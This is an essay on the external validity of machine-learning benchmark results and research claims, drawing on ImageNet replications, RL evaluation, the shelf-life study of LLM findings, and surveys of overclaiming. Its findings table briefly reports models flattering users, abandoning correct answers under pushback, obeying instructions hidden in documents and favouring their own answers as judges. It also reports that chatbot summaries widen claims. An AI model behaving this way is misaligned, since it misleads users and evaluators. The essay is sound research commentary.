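| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

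The 95% interval for PNASNet's original score was 82.5% to 83.2%, and the new score was ten points below it. The interval was correct for new draws from the original source, but the new data turned out to differ from that source despite a careful attempt to reconstruct it.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

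Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the errors on the old and new test sets, while $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors over all the images that the old and new procedures could have produced. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the harm from years of tuning models on the same test images. The middle bracket, the distribution gap, is the effect of differences between the old and new procedures. The last bracket is chance variation in which new images were drawn, which accounts for at most about one point with 10,000 images.

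If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since researchers had had the longest time to fit them to the old images. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the new scores lay close to the line

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

so a lead of 2 points on the old images became about 2.2 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from the distribution gap. They concede that tuning might have inflated all the scores by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

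Recht and colleagues also showed that a small change in how test images are selected can produce such a gap. On average, 71% of the workers who saw an image from the original test set agreed that it showed its class. Recht and colleagues built three new sets from the same pool of photographs. All three had correct labels, but they differed in how often workers had picked the images.

| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
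|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy fell by 14 points from the easiest set to the hardest, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the tested neural networks that came after AlexNet. The figure of −11.8 may be somewhat too pessimistic. Only about ten workers judged each image, and in a pool with many poor photographs, a score of seven votes out of ten is more likely to be too high by chance than too low. The matched images may therefore have been harder than their votes suggested. Either way, a statement such as "this model is 83% accurate at recognising objects" depends on how the test images were selected, which most readers are never told.

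### Why the order survived

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, as an illustration only, of how scores can drop so far without changing places. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill $s$. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

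where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images raise $\mu$ for everybody, so all the scores fall and the classifier with the most skill stays in front. Take two classifiers with scores of 80% and 78%. A rise in difficulty that pulls the better one down to 68.9% pulls the other down to 66.4%, and the lead grows from 2 points to 2.5. Near the top of the scale there is little room for a difference in skill to show, which may be why the slope was so steep on CIFAR-10. There the best model scored 98.4% and another model 97.1%, and on the new images they scored 95.5% and 93.0%.

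Small leads were less reliable. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new images, and the model that had ranked fourth came first. The old ranking was a good guide for choosing between AlexNet and ResNet-152, but little help in choosing among the top four.

### Different images, same ranking

Recht and colleagues tested finished models, but a claim about a method is about how new models trained with it will perform, possibly on very different data. The best evidence on that comes from Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

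In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, by searching the captions without looking at the images. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the recreated version. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how ImageNet's makers chose their images. People who look at images before accepting them tend to keep stereotypical ones, whereas captions contain too little information to select images that way.

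Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used the same approach to build *ImageNot*, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible. It has the same number of classes and about as many images, but the classes are different and the images come from a noisy web crawl that was not cleaned by hand. They trained well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The improvement each design made over its predecessors was also strongly correlated across the two datasets. They found the same when they fine-tuned existing models.

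The comparison covered six designs, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. Six designs can be ranked in 720 orders, so luck is a poor explanation for a perfect match. But each of the six was a landmark that had clearly improved on earlier results, so the experiment provides little evidence about designs whose scores differ by half a point. It also tested only one task, naming what is in a picture. Recht and colleagues cite work on somewhat different tasks by Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that the better ImageNet models usually did better there too.

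### The case for claiming a ranking

Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, has studied both what went wrong with them and why they drove progress anyway. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes a description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning" and presents Hardt as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

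*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, answers this question for model rankings, which are all that researchers need to choose between two designs. Much of what distorts scores shifts every model's score in the same direction, so it cancels out when models are compared.

Wrong labels are a good example. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, regardless of how the models answer. A model with a true accuracy of $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

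$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 78% score 74% and 72.4%. Both scores are about six points too low, but the better model still scores higher.

Hardt's group proved that if labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per image rather than take a majority vote among several. For example, a budget of 3,000 labels can cover 1,000 images with three labels each or 3,000 images with one each. The majority vote cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.8%, so a true lead of 2 points shows up as 1.9 points instead of 1.6. But the larger test has a standard error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, so the lead measured in standard errors is almost one and a half times as large with single labels. A benchmark built this way would estimate each model's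 accuracy less well but identify the better model more reliably.

All of this requires that the errors affect the models equally. If the labellers and model B both tend to confuse Irish terriers with Airedales, the wrong labels raise B's score, and adding images will only make a wrong ranking look more certain. The stricter tests for coding agents affected some agents more than others, and moved the leading agent to fifth place.

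### Language models that learned from different data

The image classifiers had also learned from the same training images, so differences in their scores came mainly from their design and training procedure. Salaudeen and Hardt kept this condition with ImageNot by training every design on the same new data.

Developers of language models choose their own training data and usually keep it secret. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems will do better on mathematics benchmarks than its general ability would suggest, and may do no better at anything else. A single skill $s$, as assumed above, then no longer describes each language model. If one model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on law, and another scores 70% on both, their order on an overall leaderboard depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. The model that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on rewritten MuSR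 problems is an extreme case, since it would have risen in a ranking based on MuSR but not in one based on the TrueDetective mysteries.

A model's training cutoff can have a similar effect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are genuine, tested language models on citations from 2021 to 2023 and then on papers from 2024 and 2025. On the newer papers, the share of genuine papers called fake rose sharply for most of the models. They also caught a larger share of the fakes, but only because they were flagging nearly everything. Two Anthropic models with later training cutoffs, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, showed no such rise. The newer papers were therefore harder only for models that had never come across them, and a ranking on old citations would not have predicted the ranking on new ones.

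Two models in *HALLMARK* were 0.3 points apart in each of two rounds of data collection, but a different one led each time, and the benchmark's makers declined to rank them.

These failures are consistent with Hardt's argument, which explains when to expect them. A ranking carries over if the change of conditions affects the competitors equally. The invented paper is more likely to meet this condition than a leaderboard of commercial models, provided that its researchers trained A and B on the same data. A rival laboratory can check whether A's lead would hold for its own data by retraining both methods, as Salaudeen and Hardt did.

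### When unseen questions stop being a challenge

Recht and colleagues worried about a gap in performance between old and new questions. Some researchers have recently raised the opposite concern, that for certain language models the gap between questions they were trained on and questions they were not has disappeared.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which a model tries each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions, as usual. They trained a second copy, the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Both then took the test. The oracle performance gap is

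$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where each $P$ is a score on the test. A student who has seen the exam paper in advance should beat one who has only done the homework, so one would expect a clear gap.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, there was almost none:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training questions | Trained on the test questions |
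|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics from several sources) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

A smaller model gave similar results, with a gap of at most about 1%. Chen and colleagues also found small gaps with another training algorithm, with a Llama model, and on questions about medicine, logic and general facts.

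They interpret this to mean that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish a model that has learned to reason from one that has learned to match patterns. The table is also consistent with a more favorable reading, that the first copy generalized as well as could be hoped to new questions from the same source. The training may give a model little to memorize, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

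The comparison with ordinary supervised training does not settle the matter either. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model to imitate written solutions to the MATH training questions, it scored 42.0%, which is 35% lower than the 64.2% scored by a supervised oracle trained on the test itself. But the model had scored 68.8% before any of this training, so supervised training made it worse in both cases, and part of the gap may reflect how badly the training went.

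The stronger evidence comes from tests on questions that differ from the original ones. In one, Chen and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems and trained a model on 2,000 that were close in meaning. They then compared it with the untrained model on five sets of 80 problems, each set further in meaning from the training problems than the last.

| Distance from the training problems | Gain, 3B model | Gain, 7B model |
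|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the negative numbers at the bottom as evidence that training can do harm outside the area it covers. With 80 problems per set, though, −2.5 points is a net loss of two problems, well within the noise. The steady decline is more convincing because it appears in both models. For the 7B model, a researcher would report a gain of 7 points after testing only on the closest problems, but a gain of 1 after testing only on the fourth set.

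In another test, Chen and colleagues changed a rule of mathematics inside the question, for example by declaring that addition comes before multiplication, and counted an answer as correct only if the model followed the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% for the 7B model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model. The larger model still did better, but its lead shrank from 10.6 points to 5.2. Flawed questions can't explain much of the drop in accuracy, because three doctoral students checked a sample and judged about 95% of the questions solvable. However, Chen and colleagues did not compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so the training may not have caused the weakness.

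Averages can hide such weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues split MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained one model on each level. The models had nearly identical average scores across all five levels, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones.

One proposed remedy is for benchmarks to report results by difficulty and include questions far from the training data. Another popular remedy is the dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group formalised this idea and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of adding questions.

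### Findings about models that are no longer the latest

Many papers on language models report how models behave, often that they fail at something, rather than introduce a new method. The findings usually come from tests of whatever models were available at the time. To see how many such findings are still true, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 of them on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They published the results in November 2026 in *The shelf life of LLM findings*.

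In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations, although some still do.

For each finding, they ran the same experiment on the panel of models and measured the size of the effect relative to the original paper, where 1 means equally strong and 0 means gone. They fitted a trend line to these sizes against the models' release dates. They counted a finding as expired if the line was at or below a fifth of the original effect on September 30, 2026. If the effect is a simple proportion, the finding about citations would expire once the line fell from 55% to 11%.

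| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | judges' preference for longer answers, invented names of software packages, obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgements |
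| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | judges' preference for their own answers, praise that follows the user's taste, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the findings had weakened or no longer held within 15 months of publication. In one case, models used to prefer abstracts written by AI, but the trend now points slightly the other way.

Whether a finding counts as expired depends on the threshold and on the use of a trend. An effect that has shrunk to 19% of its original size counts as expired, while one at 21% does not. Because the verdict comes from the end of a fitted line, a few unusual recent models can shift it. A finding can also count as expired while some models still show it strongly, which matters to anyone who uses one of those models.

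Queen and Zou's choice of findings matters as much. They picked widely cited ones, on topics ranging from flattery and safety to long documents and cultural bias. These 50 are not a random sample of all findings about language models. If they were, the 95% interval around the 44% would run from 31% to 58%. Obscure findings may last longer, because engineers are more likely to work on a startling failure that is widely cited, or they may have been shakier to begin with. The study is good evidence that published findings about language models often go out of date within a couple of years, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

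A finding can become outdated without having been wrong. Walters and Wilder reported what GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and the behavior of a 2026 model can't make that report false. The general claim that language models invent most of their citations is outdated. That claim treats the model as a random factor, but a 2023 study could sample only from the models available then. Testing ten more of them would have given a better average for that year, but it would not have shown how the next generation would behave. To show that an original result was wrong rather than outdated, someone would have to repeat the experiment on the original model.

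Some findings might hold for longer if they were stated in terms of a cause. The claim that language models call recent papers fake was already untrue of two models in *HALLMARK*. The claim that models tend to call papers fake if those papers appeared after the models' training data ended fits all the results above, and could well be true of next year's models and papers.

### Old models in new papers

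Publication delays make the problem worse. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies, calculated how old the tested models were when each study came out. In one study of finance exams, the newest model tested was about three weeks old. In others, the newest model family tested had been on the market for more than 600 days. A January 2026 paper on medical cases tested a version of GPT-5 that was only about five months old, but GPT-5.2 was already available.

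*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, discusses a paper published in the journal PLOS One in April 2026. The paper reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences, but all the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not object to the design, and the paper acknowledges the limitation in its discussion. The problem is that the paper makes a claim about "generative AI" after testing only GPT-4o. Including the model's name and a date in the claim would have fixed this.

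Turner advises publishing before peer review, while the results are still current. This shortens the delay, but a claim about all models can still become outdated later.

### Why leads lasted longer than failures

When three ImageNet models were tested on new images, a large lead held up much better than a small one. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones, but its 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared. The absolute scores of all three models fell by more than ten points.

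A large effect did not protect a finding when the models changed. The finding that 55% of citations were fake no longer held for newer models, probably because people work to remove failures. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". Once a paper has shown that models can't count letters, every developer has a reason to fix the problem. Fewer have a reason to stop a model from preferring its own answers when it acts as a judge, and that effect grew stronger.

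The invented paper's scores of 73% and 71% on the second dataset are probably a poor guide to scores on other questions. The ranking of A above B is more likely to hold, at least on questions like those in the first dataset, where A led by 5 points. It is harder to tell whether A would help a larger or newer model. The ImageNot experiment carried six designs over to new images, and the shelf-life study followed the behaviour of finished models, but neither tested whether a training method that helps one generation of language models also helps the next. The invented paper has no evidence on this either, since its researchers trained only one model with each method.

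## How often papers claim more than they tested

The invented paper's claim that A "improves reasoning" goes well beyond what it tested. Several teams have read large numbers of real papers to find out how often this happens. Judging every claim in thousands of papers would take too long, so they counted signs that are easier to check, such as a missing statistical test or an abstract about "AI" in a paper that tested one model.

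In their 2021 review of 107 surveys, Liao and colleagues separated failures of internal and external validity. An internal failure makes the comparison unreliable even on the benchmark. In machine translation, for example, papers often omit the settings they used to calculate BLEU, the standard score. Changing those settings can move a score by up to 1.8, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 apart. An external failure occurs when a system's lead on the benchmark is real but doesn't carry over to related problems. We can't estimate from the review how common these failures are, because critics tend to write about areas where they have found something wrong.

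### Surveys of language-model papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences using a keyword search, a language model and a final check by experts. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about the papers. To check consistency, two people reviewed the same 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate.

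Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, which would help to justify a claim about questions outside the benchmark.

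de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, examined more than 2,000 papers on large language models, chosen from the most cited papers that refer to the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 report. Of these, 57% claimed state-of-the-art results, meaning results better than any before. Only a quarter of the papers with such claims included statistical tests, a smaller share than among the other papers, and 39% had no section on limitations.

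GPT-4o labelled the papers, and de Wynter checked 100 of them by hand for each question and found that the labels were right about 92% of the time on average. If GPT-4o mislabelled 8% of the papers with tests and 8% of those without, the true share with tests would be about 20% instead of 25%.

Between 2023 and 2024, statistical tests became less common in papers that claimed state-of-the-art results, and claims that language models can reason became more common. Papers that claimed models can reason often used language models and no humans as graders, while those that claimed they can't typically used only human graders. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference in graders.

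### Error bars and repeated runs

Statistical tests are even rarer in medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers on image classification or segmentation (outlining structures such as organs and tumours) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

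Other fields do much better. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies related to SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class to help a model learn it. The share of these without a significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021.

| Survey | Papers | Share with statistical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues | Medical imaging, 2023 | 13% (classification), 10% (segmentation) |
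| Bean and colleagues | New language-model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | 16%, including uncertainty estimates |
| de Wynter | Language-model papers claiming state-of-the-art results, 2020–2024 | about 25% |
| *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* | Studies related to SMOTE, all years | 73% |

Nineteen of the SMOTE studies used statistical tests to compare their method with several competitors, typically about six, but didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. Only 24 of the 71 studies reported standard deviations, so readers of the others usually can't tell whether the gap between the best two scores is larger than the variation between runs.

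Counts of repeated runs come from much smaller samples. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) discusses four earlier papers on reducing false alarms in factory inspection, none of which showed results from more than one run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations, including the software, settings and costs. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so someone else might well get different numbers.

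### A claim without error bars can be true

A paper that reports no error bars may still have used several runs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports no error bars or significance tests, but its checklist mentions three seeds for every method. One run can also be enough if the difference is large and the noise is small. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of how many claims are false.

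For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top method was actually no better than the runner-up, given its lead and the number of test images. The typical lead was 0.01, which is one percentage point of accuracy in the classification papers. The typical classification test set had 500 images.

Suppose that only the new method is right on 30 of those images and only the old one on 25. The new method leads by five images, or one point, and McNemar's test gives

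$$z = \frac{30-25}{\sqrt{30+25}} \approx 0.67$$

If neither method was favoured in advance, the probability that the new one is no better is about 25%. With eight times as many images and the same proportions, that probability would fall to about 3%. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise concluded that confirming a one-point lead requires a test set at least eight times the typical size.

The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. For segmentation papers, the figures were 53% and 25%. The calculation depends on how often two models are right on the same images. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other datasets. Reasonable changes to the estimate didn't alter their conclusion.

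The reported percentages imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims are false, not 86%, because under this method's assumptions a model with the higher score has at most a 50% chance of being no better. Most of the claims are probably true, but a reader can't tell which ones. The calculation accounts only for chance in which images were in the test set. If researchers tried several versions of their method on the same test set and reported the best, the real share of false claims would be higher.

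### How wording widens a claim

A claim can be too broad even when good statistics support it. The statement "language models cannot plan" is a generic, a present-tense generalisation about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It doesn't specify which models, which kind of planning or which year. Readers may take it to apply to models nobody has built yet.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47% to 58%) draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class instead of about the models tested.

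A DeepSeek language model classified a little over 40% of the abstracts as drawing general conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor then corrected for the model's errors using 231 papers that they had also classified themselves, so the final estimate depends heavily on this small sample. In the uncorrected data, the odds of a general conclusion rose by 23% per year. At that rate, a share of 40% would grow to 55% in three years.

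A general conclusion may be justified if a paper tested a wide range of models. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three weaknesses. These papers tested a model about a generation behind the best available, used a basic setup or omitted important settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. In fields where such a comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all three weaknesses. The share rose to 36.8% when either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison was enough to count as the third. Any estimate of how often papers overclaim depends on choices like this.

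Papers also widen their claims by treating a dataset as if it were a whole task. Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem, which is a particular dataset with a scoring rule, from a task, which people define in words. For example, ImageNet scored by accuracy is a learning problem, while image classification is a task. Bean and colleagues illustrate the difference with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve similar problems with larger numbers.

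Abstracts also leave out limits that the rest of the paper acknowledges, as in the PLOS One paper that tested only GPT-4o and drew conclusions about "generative AI". Many recent models have a reasoning mode that works through a problem at length before answering, which can greatly affect their scores. Among papers that tested such models, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of the full texts they could read disclosed whether the mode was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Short abstracts have to omit some details, but a doctor who reads only that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" cannot tell that the test used a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

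These differences in wording affect how widely people think a result applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". People rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with generics, both alternatives lowered ratings moderately, the past tense by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30.

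### Chatbots that drop the qualifiers

Many people now read a chatbot's summary instead of the paper, and the summary can broaden the paper's claims further. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

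Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of the summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 also widened many claims, while the Claude models widened far fewer. For full medical articles, summaries by the language models had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as summaries by expert writers at a medical journal's summary service.

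The study used the original text as its standard and didn't test whether the broader claims were true. Its newest models date from early 2025 and have since been replaced, so these rates may no longer hold. The later experiment by Peters and colleagues suggests that the tendency persisted in the next generation. They asked people and two chatbots to choose the best wording for a statistically significant finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic in 52% of its answers, while 6% of the people chose it. DeepSeek-V3.1, like most of the people, preferred "this study suggests".

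### Why authors overclaim

Computing cost is the most concrete explanation. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark paper on agents that organise knowledge about fruit-fly genes, says that influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, lack confidence intervals because they are expensive to run. It offers no measurements to support this, and none of the eight agent papers among the twelve audited reported what its evaluation cost.

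Cost can explain why researchers do only one run, but not why they omit every kind of error bar. A single run is enough to calculate a confidence interval that reflects the choice of questions, as *FlyAOC* does by resampling its genes. The medical-imaging researchers could also have tested their leads with predictions they already had, at almost no cost.

The habits of a field probably matter more for the use of statistical tests. The two most common tests in the SMOTE studies are the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests, which Demšar recommended in 2006, and testing became much more common afterwards. This shows that a field's practice can change, though it doesn't prove that Demšar's paper caused the change. Wording also varies between fields. In the sample used by Peters and Chin-Yee, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of 100 from general science journals.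 Part of this gap may be justified, because a result in chemistry often applies more widely than a trial on one group of patients.

Incentives are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is weaker. De Wynter blames pressure to publish quickly and an overloaded review system, but didn't measure either. MICCAI accepted about 30% of submissions in 2023, and most of the accepted papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed claimed to beat earlier methods. Reviewers may favour such claims, or nearly every submission may make them, and finding out which would require a comparison with the rejected papers.

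Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the best available. If authors commonly picked weak models to get a striking failure, as a cynical version of the incentive explanation holds, the models in papers with negative conclusions should have been further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that authors may write about "AI" because they believe the tested model is representative, because abstracts are usually written that way, or because they want attention. They don't say which reason matters most.

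Researchers sometimes say that they play down limits because reviewers give lower scores to papers that admit them. None of these surveys tested this. A direct test would send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with its limits stated plainly, and compare the scores. The nearest evidence comes from the wording experiment, in which readers rated hedged conclusions slightly less credible than generics, by 0.14 points out of five. They rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible than generics, even though they took them to apply less widely. Those readers were not reviewing papers, but the result gives authors little reason to fear that a narrower claim will seem less credible.

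Some authors may not notice that they are overclaiming. Peters and colleagues found that psychologists and biomedical researchers took generics to apply less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. Among a small group of other scientists, including engineers, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, so it may not hold for machine-learning researchers. If it does, an author can write "improves reasoning" meaning on a few models and datasets, and colleagues will understand that, but readers outside the field will take it as a claim about reasoning in general.

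## How to state a claim that matches its evidence

When an abstract claims more than the experiments showed, the authors can either run more experiments or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim takes much less work, and NeurIPS has been asking for it since 2021.

### What NeurIPS asks of authors

In 2021, NeurIPS combined the concerns behind its 2019 reproducibility checklist and 2020 social impact statements in a single checklist that authors attach to their papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors should at least document the weak points of their work, even if they couldn't fix them. "No" was an acceptable answer to some questions, and reviewers were to reward openness about limitations. The template, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), had two short questions that bear on scope, one on whether the main claims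 in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and the other on whether the authors had described the limitations of their work.

By 2024 the template also had guidelines under each question, which appear in full in an appendix to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). Under these guidelines, claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". Authors may mention larger ambitions if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. They should consider the scope of their claims if they used only a few datasets or runs, and state the implicit assumptions behind their results. According to the guidelines, reviewers will not think well of a "No" on the question about claims.

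The copy attached to *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* shows that NeurIPS kept this wording in 2026. The most practical item requires authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the data split, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The researchers in the invented paper would have to write that their error bars reflect three seeds. A careful reader would then know that the bars don't include variation between datasets.

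NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its main handbook to assess how well their datasets represent the intended population, and to back any claim of "diverse or universal representation" with concrete evidence. For the evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) has reviewers check which claims a new dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations.

An author who follows all these rules will have thought about scope, but still won't know what to write after testing on three datasets.

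### Guidance from elsewhere

*Constraints on Generality* (2017), by the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, proposes that every empirical paper state the people, materials, procedures and period to which its authors expect the finding to apply, and why. The authors would then add that they have no reason to think the result depends on anything else. If another team changes something that wasn't listed and the effect disappears, this statement makes it hard for the original authors to dismiss the failure as an exception.

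*REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and sociology, also starts with the population that a claim is about. Its appendix collects evidence that researchers often fail to specify this population. In a review of 32 quantitative papers from a leading sociology journal, readers could confidently identify the target population in only nine. Of 49 studies that followed stroke patients over time, 16 did not define one.

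Naming a population is easier for authors who know where their results might fail. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers to develop exercises for identifying these limitations. While writing a paper, authors go through their decisions, such as how they framed the problem and which datasets and metrics they chose, and note the limitations each decision caused. For each limitation, they write down what they could have done instead and what reviewers, other researchers and users need to know about it. One participant had tested a model on a dataset that contained only Western music. A reader with recordings from elsewhere can act on that information, but not on a general warning that results may vary.

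In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks, and invited comments on it (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). One of the practices is to report qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this practice and proposes a few specific qualifications. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They therefore want evaluators not to present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They also want a claim to specify whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

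Advice on running a test doesn't always cover what to conclude from it. For example, a best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

### A procedure in six steps

These guidelines can be combined with the statistics of seeds, questions and datasets in a procedure that authors can follow before they write the abstract:

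1. Name the target population, including the kinds of data, tasks and models and the period.
2. Mark each condition of the experiment as fixed or random. It is random if the claim also covers values that nobody tested.
3. For each random factor, report how many values you tested and how much the result varied between them.
4. List the assumptions that connect the score to the claim, with the evidence for each.
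5. Describe a result that would refute the claim.
6. Narrow the claim until the evidence covers it.

The last step often changes the target population, so authors may have to go through the list twice. Freiesleben and Zezulka's four-step validity argument loops back in the same way.

For the invented paper, the abstract's claim that A "improves reasoning" names no limits at all, so its population is every reasoning task and every language model. If the researchers used a single prompt format, the second and third steps give this table:

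| Condition | Role in the claim | Values tested | Variation in A's lead |
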